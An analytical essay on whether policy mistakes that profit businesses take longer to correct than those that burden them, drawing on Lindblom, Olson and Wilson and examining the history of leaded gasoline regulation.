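# Asymmetric error correction when fixing a policy mistake threatens business profits

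## How muddling through is supposed to correct mistakes

In 1958 a company asked US health officials to allow more lead in gasoline, and the officials loosened the limit within a year, but removing the lead took decades.

Governments usually change a rule a little, watch what happens and change it again, rather than work from a comprehensive plan. Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale University, called this "muddling through" and defended it when many writers on government thought it a failing. He did so partly on the grounds that a society moving by small steps can notice and correct its errors. Some twenty years later, he argued that business has more influence over democratic governments than any other group. If both arguments are right, firms may speed up the correction of mistakes that cost them money and delay the correction of mistakes that earn them money.

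### The case for small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 article in *Public Administration Review*, Lindblom argued that officials handle complex problems by choosing directly among a handful of policies that differ slightly from the present one. The textbook method of rational decision requires them to settle their objectives, list the possible policies, work out all the consequences of each and pick the best. He argued that nobody can do this for a complex problem, because they lack the knowledge and time and because people do not agree on the objectives. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, gave the federal budget as an example. The document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings behind it, and he doubted that any person or committee could make the comparisons needed for a real overview.

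Muddling through is supposed to correct mistakes because each choice is only one in a series. In the 1959 article, Lindblom gave four reasons why officials who move in small steps avoid serious lasting mistakes. They have learned from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. They don't need to take big steps whose results no one knows enough to predict. They can test the predictions behind each step when they take the next. And they "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly", or at least more quickly than officials who take big steps far apart.

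Lindblom's claim is modest. He compared small steps with large ones, not with an ideal rate of correction, and he qualified even that comparison twice. More importantly, all four reasons explain how officials who already want to correct an error could do so easily. They don't explain what would make officials want to correct it.

Mistakes may also be harder to repair than Lindblom assumed. Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, objects that Lindblom conflated remedying a decision with reversing it, and that he overlooked what political scientists now call path dependence, in which a decision gives rise to institutions and habits that make it hard to reverse. One of Lindblom's own examples was a traffic engineer who relieves congestion with a series of one-way streets. Pal argues that even a change that small soon has passionate partisans, and anyone who wants to undo it has to deal with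 them. The objection seems right, and it matters here because a policy that earns somebody money has such partisans from the day it takes effect.

Lindblom called the full method disjointed incrementalism. It compares a few familiar options, proceeds by trial and error, and divides the work among many participants. It has more or less vanished as a school of policy-making, but Bendor (2015) argues in *Incrementalism* that its components are flourishing, especially in computer science and operations research. He picks out three: searching close to the current solution, adapting it repeatedly, and drawing on the intelligence of many minds. Having many minds is crucial for repairing mistakes, because an official who examines few options and few consequences is bound to miss something important that somebody else has to catch.

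### Watchdogs and mutual adjustment

Lindblom answered the problem of missed consequences by arguing that almost every interest in a country like the United States has a "watchdog", an agency or organised group that makes the interest its business. A watchdog can prevent an injury or seek redress afterwards, so no one has to keep all of society's values in view as long as someone is looking after each of them. Lindblom conceded that one agency might destroy a value before another acted to protect it. He also said explicitly that he was not claiming every interest has a sufficiently powerful watchdog, only that the arrangement often takes account of more of what a society cares about than a planner could.

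The 1961 paper gives the example of a President and some advisers who agree on a great expansion of highways for reasons of national defence, congestion and economic development. They ignore the effects on the revenue of existing toll roads, homes in the way, road deaths and churchgoing. When the plan reaches Congress, if not before, representatives of the states or of the toll-road authorities speak up, and the planners modify the programme to satisfy them. Other interests wait for the congressional debate or lobby the administrators who will carry out the programme. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to counter the habit, whether or not they connect it with the highway programme. Lindblom added that sometimes no one acts to protect a neglected value until a decade later, when the danger to it has become plain.

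Lindblom meant the example to show that policy as a whole can be rational even though each participant ignores a great deal, and it does show that this is possible. But the toll-road authorities, who have revenue at stake, are among the first to appear in it, and the churches are the last. Lindblom lists road deaths among the neglected consequences and never returns to them. He drew no lesson from any of this, and one invented example proves nothing about how politics works. It does make clear, though, that he was promising each value attention somewhere and at some time, but not equally soon. A ten-year delay may be tolerable for Sunday attendance, but a poison that accumulates does much of its damage during the delay.

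Lindblom called the process in the example partisan mutual adjustment. Policy results from many independent participants bargaining with and reacting to one another, with no one coordinating them. The participants need not share values or even recognise a common problem. Lindblom distinguished three forms of this process, and each corrects mistakes in a different way.

In atomistic adjustment, a group makes its decision without regard to the effects on others, who then adapt as best they can. Any repair is left to those who were harmed. In deferential adjustment, a group avoids policies that would hurt another group, which prevents some mistakes. In strategic adjustment, the most familiar kind, groups persuade each other, exchange threats and promises, form alliances, or obstruct one another until the policy changes.

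All three favour participants with resources. Deference perhaps favours them most, since one motive Lindblom gave for it is fear of adverse countermoves. A group that cannot retaliate may have to absorb the harm first and complain later, without the advance protection given to a group that can. Lindblom did not go this far in 1961. He mostly set aside the question of power, explaining in a footnote that political scientists ask whether such processes guard against an excessive concentration of it, whereas he was asking whether they help us choose rationally.

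Lindblom hypothesized that policy responds more to values that many people share or that some people hold intensely, and that the resulting balance is often satisfactory. It could be satisfactory even if only a small minority took part, provided the minority's values were distributed roughly like those of everyone else who cared about the matter. That condition is hard to meet, and it could easily fail in a dispute between the makers of a product and the scattered people it harms.

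Lindblom thought "gross disparities" in influence might be a concession some groups make to others to keep their consent to constitutional democracy. He admitted that groups sometimes use the threat of withdrawing consent as blackmail, and suggested the fight against desegregation as an example.

### The privileged position of business

Lindblom took up power in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, firms rather than officials decide whether to build a plant, where to put it and how many people to hire. A government can forbid a firm to do many things, but it cannot ordinarily order the firm to invest. It has to offer inducements such as low taxes, roads, protection from competitors and rules the firm can accept. Officials also know that voters will blame them for a slump, so they have their own reasons to find out what firms need and supply much of it, even without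 lobbying. Other groups can lobby, donate and campaign as firms do, but officials do not depend on them in this way for jobs and growth. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. More recently, Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a very large factory.

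### Why small steps can be slow

Early critics, including Yehezkel Dror and Amitai Etzioni, took muddling through as an endorsement of timid and conservative government. Lindblom replied in 1979 with *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, again in *Public Administration Review*. He began by distinguishing three things that both he and his critics had confused: taking small political steps, analysing a few options at a time, and partisan mutual adjustment. Pal gives the example of the Chinese Communist Party, whose factions constantly compete for power, which does not mean that the Party makes its decisions in small steps.

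Then he turned to speed. The pace of change, Lindblom argued, is the size of the step multiplied by the frequency of steps:

speed of change = size of each step × number of steps in a given period

Small steps can come often because they don't provoke the fierce opposition that drastic proposals do. If a regulator cuts the permitted level of a pollutant every year by 5 percent of its original level, the limit falls by half in ten years. A single law could halve it overnight, but if legislatures pass such laws only once in thirty years, the annual cuts will usually halve it sooner. So incremental politics need not be slow, and Lindblom thought it the fastest method available under ordinary conditions. He wrote that "incremental changes add up; often more happens than meets the eye," and small steps can therefore also produce large changes that people would have fought in the open.

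American government seemed sluggish to its critics and to Lindblom, who thought the problem was that it changed policy too infrequently. In the United States, veto points, which are stages at which one participant can stop or delay a change of policy, make even small moves difficult and therefore rare. Some are constitutional, such as the two chambers of Congress, the president, the courts and the fifty states. Lindblom's less conventional point was that property rights also create veto points. A corporation's legal control over its plant and products lets it refuse a change until somebody musters the authority to compel it, and in practice such a refusal can stop a policy as effectively as a hostile committee chairman can. He added that firms also control information. Officials who depend on a company for the facts about its own product may not get far enough to propose a change at all.

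If this diagnosis is correct, the bolder, more comprehensive policies that critics usually recommend would do little good, because a participant who can block a small step can generally block a large one too, and has more reason to try.

In 1959 Lindblom had treated the narrow range of American policy debate as a sign of broad consensus. In the 1979 article, as Pal notes, he also acknowledged that power as well as consensus kept certain subjects, such as the distribution of income, out of serious debate. He still thought that elites had less influence on lesser issues and that mutual adjustment had more room to work there. What a refinery may put in its fuel is presumably a lesser issue, so the argument about vetoes matters more in that case than any argument about forbidden subjects. Lindblom later blurred this distinction by arguing in *Inquiry and Change* (1990) that elites, mainly business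 elites, benefit from impairing the way ordinary citizens think.

Critics also complained that mutual adjustment among unequal participants gives unequal results. Lindblom granted this but disputed that a central authority would do better, since it may protect inequality too, with fewer rivals to challenge it. Anyone who wants to centralise has to show that the people at the centre would use their power on behalf of the weak. This is a fair reply to advocates of planning, but it leaves open whether mutual adjustment repairs some mistakes faster than others, which does not depend on how well planners would do.

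### The asymmetry thesis

A policy mistake is a rule, or the absence of one, that serves the public worse than an available alternative, judged on the evidence now accepted. A mistake is burdensome if correcting it would raise the profits of organised firms, and profitable if correcting it would lower them. Correction time runs from a stated starting point, such as the first warning, scientific agreement or an official finding, to the date the correction takes effect. The asymmetry thesis is that, where business holds a privileged position, profitable mistakes take longer on average to correct than burdensome ones when the harm to the public and the clarity of the evidence are comparable.

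Lindblom did not state this asymmetry as a law. It is an inference from his work, and the veto argument alone does not support it. Vetoes protect whatever holds when nobody acts, which is sometimes a rule that firms detest. If environmental groups, courts and rival agencies could block the repeal of bad rules as easily as firms block the adoption of good ones, both kinds of correction would be equally slow. The asymmetry also requires either that firms hold more of the effective vetoes than their opponents do, or that officials who need investment advance corrections that help firms and neglect those that threaten profits. The privileged position of business makes both conditions plausible but does not establish either. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom* separates his argument that corporate privilege is a problem for market societies from his argument that the corporation fits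 "oddly" with democratic theory. The thesis relies only on the first argument, so it does not need a complete theory of democracy.

In his earlier work, Lindblom left outsiders little room to call a policy a mistake. He held in 1961 that in many circumstances we need no test of a wise policy beyond its having emerged from a suitable process. The economist Abram Bergson, commenting on Lindblom's paper at the time, doubted that officials could appraise even a short list of options without some guiding principles of value, and he was probably right. The difficulty is smaller for mistakes of fact. Lindblom himself suggested that accurate predictions may be what makes a decision rational, and on that test a policy that rests on a false belief about a product's safety is an error whatever one's values.

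Inertia is a more serious rival to the thesis. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, observes that Lindblom spent very little time on the option of doing nothing, and suggests that research on institutions and cognitive psychology explains why the status quo persists. Such inertia would delay the repair of mistakes that burden firms as well as mistakes that profit them. Decades of leaded gasoline are therefore weak evidence for the thesis until we know how long comparable mistakes lasted when they cost firms money. The quick decision to allow more lead does not supply that comparison. On the evidence now accepted, the stricter limit was not a mistake, so officials enlarged an error within that year, at a company's request, rather than correcting one.

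## The steps of a correction and how business power slows or speeds them

To compare how long policy mistakes last, we can divide a correction into five steps. People measure the harm, trace it to its cause, and alert those with the power to act. A legislature, agency or court then chooses a remedy, which must survive any lawsuits and take effect. Real corrections sometimes skip a step or return to an earlier one, but a firm that can influence all five has many chances to slow the correction or speed it up.

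Suppose two policy mistakes affect a chemical company. The first is a rule requiring a safety test that costs the company $5 million a year and detects nothing useful. The second is the lack of any limit on its emissions of a solvent that slowly damages the kidneys of people near its plants. The company will use the same scientists, lawyers and lobbyists to get rid of the test and to keep the solvent unregulated.

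### Measuring the harm and tracing its cause

The company pays for the test every year, so it knows what the test costs, and it knows which rule requires it. If officials want proof that the test is useless, the company will gladly pay for a study and open its records. Kidney disease near the plants is much harder to detect. The patients attend different clinics, fall ill years after exposure and might have fallen ill anyway. Epidemiologists need medical records, a comparison group and figures on how much solvent escaped. The company holds the solvent figures and has no financial reason to volunteer them.

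In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed cases in which companies had early signs of a hazard, and found that the industry expected to profit by carrying on in virtually all of them. They also note that regulators often rely on information from the companies they regulate. A company can exploit this without falsifying anything by paying for studies whose methods are likely to give a favourable answer, so that a simple count of published papers favours the company.

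The company can also ask for more research. By the late 1990s it was beyond doubt that the exposure limit for beryllium, a toxic metal, did not protect workers. According to Le Menestrel and Rode, the producer Brush Wellman responded by starting new studies and convening a conference that promoted more research before anyone set a new limit. Such doubt may sometimes be sincere, and a company may reasonably want good evidence before it gives up a product. But hardly anyone will demand equally good evidence when the company complains about its useless test, because the neighbours have little reason to pay for a rebuttal.

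Firms can also speed up the discovery of a hazard that costs them money. Oyster growers in Arcachon, France, strongly supported restrictions on TBT, a poison in boat paint that threatened their stock. Inshore cod fishers in Newfoundland, whose catches were falling because of offshore fishing, commissioned a report that eventually led officials to reassess the cod stocks. Le Menestrel and Rode think such cases are a minority, but they drew their cases largely from two volumes about neglected warnings, so they cannot estimate how often firms heed a warning. Still, the victims of a profitable mistake can include organised businesses, as the oyster growers show, and we should expect those mistakes to come to light sooner.

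### Raising the alarm

Lindblom relied on watchdogs to notice what officials overlook. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) explains why the US Congress relies on them too. Members of Congress can monitor agencies through "police patrols", which means reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings in search of trouble. Or they can set up "fire alarms", which means giving citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, then waiting for complaints. Legislators who want re-election prefer fire alarms, because the people who complain do most of the monitoring and the legislator earns credit by helping them. According to Magazinnik's MIT lecture *The Bureaucracy*, McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are highly accountable to Congress, and in a very democratic way.

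This conclusion is too optimistic if some people can raise the alarm much more easily than others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard reason to expect such a difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a law benefits everyone in a group whether or not they worked for it, each member is tempted to leave the work to the rest. Olson later illustrated this with numbers in a dictionary entry, *collective action*. A member who acts alone in a group of ten identical members still gets a tenth of the benefit, which may justify the effort, but in a group of a million that share falls to a millionth.

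Olson inferred that a few large firms can usually organise on their own, whereas large groups need "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. American doctors had non-political reasons to join the American Medical Association, such as its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and its lobbying power was a by-product of their membership. The solvent company's neighbours have no such incentive to organise, and many of them don't know that they have an interest to defend. Charles Cameron's textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the similar example of future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are.

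The numbers of lobbying organisations fit this account. Cameron reports that a 2006 directory listed 13,776 organised interests in Washington. Corporations and business associations made up 47 percent of them, and public interest groups 4 percent. However, the number of organisations does not measure influence, and a single group backed by millions of voters may outweigh a hundred trade associations.

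Olson's claim was also narrower than Lindblom's, which was that officials depend on business in general for investment. Olson thought that particular industries had disproportionate power over questions of special importance to them, but that business as a whole was a large and poorly organised group, no stronger than organised labour or the farmers. He noted that support from the National Association of Manufacturers could be the "kiss of death" for a cause. Olson's version is enough to support the asymmetry thesis for most product hazards, since one industry would pay most of the cost of a repair. But if Olson is right and Lindblom is wrong, the asymmetry should be weak for mistakes whose repair would cost every firm a little.

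In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) analysed an overseer who knows less than the agency and takes cues from the media, interest groups and constituents. They argued that when this outside information is uneven, political control is uneven too, which biases what regulators do. The problem may be worse in the American states than at the federal level. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones and often lack the civil-society groups that monitor federal agencies.

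Legislators must also respond to an alarm, and most have little time or expertise to spare for the details of a rule. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, argued that lobbyists supply the missing labour and information to legislators who already agree with them. They tested this on a fight over stricter US air-quality standards for smog and soot by interviewing the lobbyists involved. Both industry groups and health and environmental groups got friendly legislators to intervene, but industry had an advantage that its campaign contributions did not explain. This supports the idea that firms get more out of each alarm than their opponents do, but it is a single case, and President Clinton still approved the stricter standards in June 1997, less than a year after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed them.

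### Deciding, and making the decision stick

Officials who have heard an alarm still have to choose a remedy and find enough support for it. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a proposal follow one of four patterns, depending on how it distributes costs and benefits.

| Who pays for the change | Who gains | Wilson's name | Example |
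|---|---|---|---|
| Many people | A few | Client politics | Opening a tax loophole |
| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole |
| A few | A different few | Interest group politics | Telecommunications rules |
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian politics | Creating US Social Security |

Cameron's chapter gives the examples of opening a loophole and of Social Security, and the other two come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching slide. The loophole is the most instructive of the four. The same tax clause is relatively easy to add and hard to remove, because both times the people who benefit from it are organised and other taxpayers are not.

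Abolishing the useless test would be client politics. The company gains and nobody loses much, unless another firm depends on selling the tests, in which case the two will oppose each other as organised groups. Limiting the solvent would be entrepreneurial politics. It needs an entrepreneur, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, to organise people who have not organised themselves. Cameron's advice to each side shows how this affects speed. Organised supporters of a change should hurry it through before the press or potential opponents notice, hiding it in a larger bill if they can. Organised opponents should delay. After a disaster has roused the public, they should insist on further study until attention moves elsewhere.

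Wilson found the usual theory of "capture", in which regulated firms determine what regulators do, much too simple, according to *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book (DeLong, 1982). Federal officials often care most about avoiding a catastrophe, but they differ in what they count as one. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration feared approving another thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, more than they feared the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. That fear prolongs mistakes that burden business. Airline regulators feared the bankruptcy of a major carrier more than high fares, which prolongs mistakes that businesses profit from. So we cannot predict from the theory alone which kind of mistake an agency will prolong.

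Wilson's scheme has another weakness. According to DeLong, the legal scholar Peter Schuck objected that often no one knows how a proposal's costs and benefits will be distributed. Cameron adds that politicians can change the distribution, so he classifies proposals by which side is organised. The US pesticide law of 1972 is an example. According to *Probability of Adoption*, a study of how such laws pass, the industry wanted a bill then because it feared a stricter one later. Congress also reduced the law's costs to business by promising owners of withdrawn pesticides the fair market value of their stocks, keeping a penalty down to $1,000 and dropping restrictions on exports. Reformers can therefore use concessions to reduce some of the opposition to correcting a profitable mistake, although the concessions may weaken the correction.

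The next step is often court. If an agency limits the solvent, the company can sue. A judge who finds a flaw in the agency's reasoning can strike the limit down but ordinarily cannot write a better one, so the agency has to start its decision again. If the agency abolishes the test instead, the company has no reason to sue, and any challenge has to come from someone with money, lawyers and a legal right to bring the case. The company can also stop testing the next day, but it may need two years to install equipment that captures the solvent. That two-year delay in correcting a profitable mistake would not be caused by political power.

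### How small handicaps multiply

A modest disadvantage at each stage can produce a very long delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a repair has to pass four veto points and that its supporters make one attempt a year. Each veto point lets the repair through with probability p, the four outcomes are independent, and a failure at any of them sends supporters back to the beginning. Then:

chance that an attempt succeeds = p × p × p × p = p⁴

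average wait in years = 1 ÷ p⁴

If p, the chance of passing each stage, is 0.8, an attempt succeeds 41 percent of the time and the average wait is 2.4 years. If p is 0.4, an attempt succeeds 2.6 percent of the time and the average wait is 39 years. Halving the chance at each stage therefore makes supporters of the second repair wait sixteen times as long on average.

The assumptions do most of the work here, as a few variations make clear.

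| Assumption | Average wait at 0.8 | Average wait at 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent veto points | 2.4 years | 39 years | 16 |
| Two independent veto points | 1.6 years | 6.3 years | 4 |
| Four veto points that always agree | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 2 |
| Four veto points tried one a year, with each approval lasting | 5 years | 10 years | 2 |

The sixteenfold gap also arises only if opponents can halve the odds at all four veto points. If they could do so at only one, the average wait would rise from 2.4 to 4.9 years. Supporters who faced odds of 0.4 at each veto point but could try four times a year would wait about ten years instead of 39. The odds are also unlikely to stay the same for decades, since elections replace officials, evidence accumulates and a scandal can change many people's minds at once.

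Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of multiplication famous in their book *Implementation*, using it to suggest that it is surprising when any federal programme works. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined their model and concluded that its result depends on its assumptions, its probabilities have no empirical basis, and it fits only one special case of how officials carry out policy. The same criticisms apply to the calculation above, which shows that business power could produce very unequal delays without being overwhelming at any one stage, but does not estimate how unequal the delays are.

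There is little good data on whether proposals that threaten profits fail more often than others. Cameron describes a study by Paul Burstein, who drew a random sample of the policy proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990 and found that most failed. Burstein did not record which interests were organised on each side, so we cannot use his study to compare proposals that threatened profits with the rest.

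### When to start the clock

The measured length of a correction can vary several-fold depending on the starting point. Suppose a doctor reports a cluster of kidney disease in 1960, scientists broadly agree on the cause by 1980, an agency makes an official finding in 1985 and a limit takes effect in 1990. The correction took thirty years counting from the doctor's report, ten from the scientific agreement or five from the official finding.

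Counting the delay from the official finding leaves out the time people spent measuring the harm and tracing its cause, when a company that controls the data may have had the most influence. Starting from the first warning includes that time but introduces hindsight. We remember the doctor who gave a warning in 1960 because the warning was right, but other doctors gave warnings that proved unfounded, and officials could not have known at the time which of them to believe.

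With burdensome mistakes, firms often object before the rule takes effect. Their first complaint is not a first warning in the same sense, since they would probably have objected to a good rule too. A fair comparison has to use the same event for both kinds of mistake. Scientific agreement is probably the best single event for judging how quickly officials act on what is known, but the first warning is better for judging how much harm people suffered in the meantime. Ideally, researchers should report both.

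Studies that compare correction times also need to include mistakes that nobody has yet repaired. A list of completed repairs leaves these out, which makes whichever kind of mistake lasts longer look quicker to fix than it is.

Finally, removing a rule quickly can create a mistake instead of correcting one. Suppose officials abolish ten safety rules within a year of an industry's complaints, and later evidence shows that four were useless and six protected people. The officials have removed four false positives, which are controls on hazards that are not real, and created six false negatives, which are real hazards left uncontrolled. A researcher who records ten quick corrections will think this government learns well from its errors, when it may only be granting the industry's requests. If the asymmetry thesis is right, the six new mistakes will also be slow to repair, because businesses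 now profit from them.

### Inertia as a rival explanation

Inertia could delay the correction of policy mistakes whether they benefit or burden business, and research cited in Atkinson's *Lindblom's lament* suggests how. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as more actors gain the power to veto changes and as their views diverge. Economists have also found that efficient reforms are less likely to pass when people can't tell in advance who will gain or lose, even if the reforms would have proved popular.

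Psychologists have found a similar bias towards inaction. Many people judge harm from inaction more leniently than harm from action. Atkinson gives the example of parents who refuse a vaccine even though its risk of death is less than half that of the disease it prevents. Having to account for a decision can make this bias worse. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who had to account for their choice resisted releasing a drug that might have lethal side effects, even when its benefits outweighed its risks.

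Inertia preserves the default, meaning whatever holds while nobody acts. It keeps a dangerous product on sale if companies may sell until a regulator proves harm, and it keeps a useful product off the market if they need approval first. Mistakes that are profitable for businesses probably fall under the permissive default more often, because many of them are missing rules, while many mistakes that burden businesses are rules already in force. A difference in correction times could therefore come from the defaults. To rule this out, we would have to compare the two kinds of mistake under the same default.

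The asymmetry could also have a psychological cause. Most people will not stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stand to win at least $30, because they feel losses more keenly than gains. If managers share this trait, they will fight harder to keep a profit they already have than to escape a burden of the same size. Atkinson does not apply the finding in this way, and large firms may well be more calculating than people in experiments. But if firms react to losses as people do, profitable mistakes would last longer even in a country where business had no privileged position.

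### What would confirm or refute the thesis

A good test would start with a list of mistakes not chosen for their notoriety, such as all the hazards and rules that an official body reviewed over some period. Researchers would match profitable and burdensome mistakes on size of harm, clarity of evidence, the default, number of veto points and the time the repair physically requires, then measure how long each lasted, starting from the same event. The thesis would gain considerable support if the profitable mistakes lasted clearly longer, especially if the gap narrowed where the victims included an organised industry like the Arcachon oyster growers. The thesis would be wrong if the two kinds lasted about equally long, or if burdensome mistakes lasted longer, as the judge Frank Easterbrook predicted for errors in antitrust law.

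Few collections of cases are good enough for such matching, so a change within a single case may be more informative. Suppose a company has fought a ban on its product for years and then develops a substitute that would earn it more. The company's interest has changed, but the evidence of harm, the law and the officials have not. Inertia is a poor explanation for the earlier delay if the officials adopt the ban soon afterwards, but if they keep hesitating, the company's opposition probably didn't cause the delay.

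## Leaded gasoline and control of the evidence

Leaded gasoline is close to such a case, because General Motors helped create the product and half a century later needed to get rid of it. For most of that time, the companies that sold the lead additive also paid for the research into whether it was harming anyone. This probably delayed a correction more than any vote or lawsuit did, because officials have little basis for acting without evidence of harm.

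### Early warnings and a short suspension

An engine knocks when the air and fuel in a cylinder burn too early, which wastes power and can damage the engine. In December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knock. Treating a gallon cost about a penny, according to *Ethyl*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005). Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year.

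People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and four scientists warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, about tetraethyl lead. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether leaded gasoline might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive.

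General Motors had asked Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, to study the lead additive, but he declined because the terms left him too little freedom. The US Bureau of Mines accepted a contract that let General Motors control the results and when they were released. In October 1924, workers who made the additive at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became delirious and violent, and five died within about a week. Kovarik counts at least nineteen deaths at the plants of Standard Oil, DuPont and General Motors. With reporters asking questions, General Motors told the government that it was time to publish. The Bureau announced on 31 October that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, pointed out that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust accumulate.

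New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. In April 1925 Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop very gradually. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he expected leaded gasoline to be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

On 5 May 1925, at the Surgeon General's suggestion, Ethyl suspended sales nationwide. At a public conference two weeks later, industry representatives argued that they had no substitute. Kovarik makes a strong case that this was false, which matters because allowing leaded gasoline was not a policy mistake if no substitute existed. Midgley himself had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. Four months after the conference, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were equal or superior to the leaded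 product. Benzene causes cancer, and a blend needed 10 to 20 percent alcohol to match the effect of a few grams of lead, but refiners were already selling some of these fuels.

The conference called for a committee of medical experts and sensibly insisted that only public funds pay for its study, but the committee finished in seven months. Its investigators examined drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities and found some damage to red blood cells but no decisive sign of lead poisoning. To estimate how much lead everyone else would breathe, one member relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in an engine that had run for only 1,000 hours. Lead collects in a new engine at first and comes out of the exhaust later, so the estimate was far too low.

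In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Ethyl resumed sales within months. The company's president promised to follow the committee's proposed safety rules. This apparently relieved the pressure on the states to enact the rules, and no state did.

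The committee's finding was defensible, given what it knew. The mistake was ending the suspension before anyone had taken responsibility for the follow-up studies. Once leaded gasoline was back on sale, Ethyl had no reason to want those studies, and the Public Health Service could not require them.

### The request of 1958

The industry observed a voluntary limit of 3 cubic centimetres (cc) of tetraethyl lead per gallon. The 1926 committee had taken this limit from the commercial practice of the time, so it had never been a health standard. In November 1958 Ethyl's president asked the Surgeon General for advice on raising it to 4 cc.

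According to the Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), five specialists met in Washington on 8 January 1959. Two were public health officials, two worked for Eastman Kodak and the Mine Safety Appliances Company, and the fifth directed the Industrial Hygiene Foundation. They heard technical and medical evidence, mainly from Ethyl, between ten and half past four, and met for another two and a half hours the next morning.

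In their letter to the Surgeon General, the specialists wrote that the lack of medical data made a conclusive answer impossible. They called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926, which would have shown how much lead people's bodies held before leaded gasoline became common. Meanwhile, the additive in an average gallon of American gasoline had risen from about 0.03 cc to about 2 cc. They noted that some authorities believed the population was already close to the tolerable limit, but concluded that the available data did not indicate a significant increase in the hazard. They advised the industry to raise the lead content slowly and again asked for the studies.

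The Surgeon General's office sent Ethyl the report on 21 August. On 4 September, Ethyl Corporation (1959) replied that it had told its domestic customers they could use up to 4 cc. Ethyl got its answer within ten months, but the 1926 committee had been waiting for its studies for thirty-three years.

The reason for the increase was economic. In *4th CC and Motor 33 Mix*, a draft article for Ethyl's magazine, Cook (1959) explained that more lead would let refiners postpone or avoid buying expensive equipment for raising octane. Cook also wrote that the industry had adopted the old limit "for economic rather than public health reasons".

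This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the studies would have come later even if officials had been wholly impartial. Approving a request takes a meeting, whereas measuring lead in thousands of people takes money and years of work. The decision also seems to have had little practical effect. Ethyl expected the higher limit to raise the national average to about 3 cc of additive per gallon by 1963, but in 1973 the average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead. One cc of the additive holds roughly a gram of lead, so this was about 2.2 cc, much the same as in the mid-1950s.

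Ethyl benefited from the lack of evidence. The specialists could have told the company to wait for the missing studies. Instead, they let the increase go ahead because no one had shown that it would do harm, although no one could have shown this without those studies.

### Kehoe's standard of proof and Patterson's challenge

Ethyl's medical evidence in 1959 came from Robert Kehoe, who had been the leading authority on lead and health since the 1920s. He was medical director of Ethyl, a professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati and director of the Kettering Laboratory, where the lead industry paid for his research. Kehoe held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can get rid of it, that it is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold.

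Kehoe also held that leaded gasoline should stay on sale unless critics demonstrated that it was making the public ill. He applied this rule in a way that made it almost impossible to satisfy, though the rule itself can sound reasonable because no company can prove that its product will never hurt anyone. He looked for symptoms that a doctor could detect in an examination, so a child who learned a little more slowly would not have counted. He put the threshold for such symptoms at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. He treated the usual amount of lead in the body as natural because he found some in everyone he tested, including members of a remote tribe in Central America. Few scientists outside his laboratory were studying the question.

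Kehoe gave volunteers extra lead in their food for years, and some of his results were less reassuring than his conclusions. According to the Public Health Service summary, lead in the blood and urine of those on the larger doses kept rising for as long as four years without slowing. None of the volunteers fell ill. Kehoe estimated that a person could safely absorb about 60 micrograms a day, but that only twice that amount might be dangerous over ten years or more.

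In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in twenty children who had survived lead poisoning, but his research did not continue. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials had offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it.

The most damaging challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While trying to calculate the age of the earth from the lead in meteorites, he found that lead from the air, water and his own hair was contaminating his samples. After he learned to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

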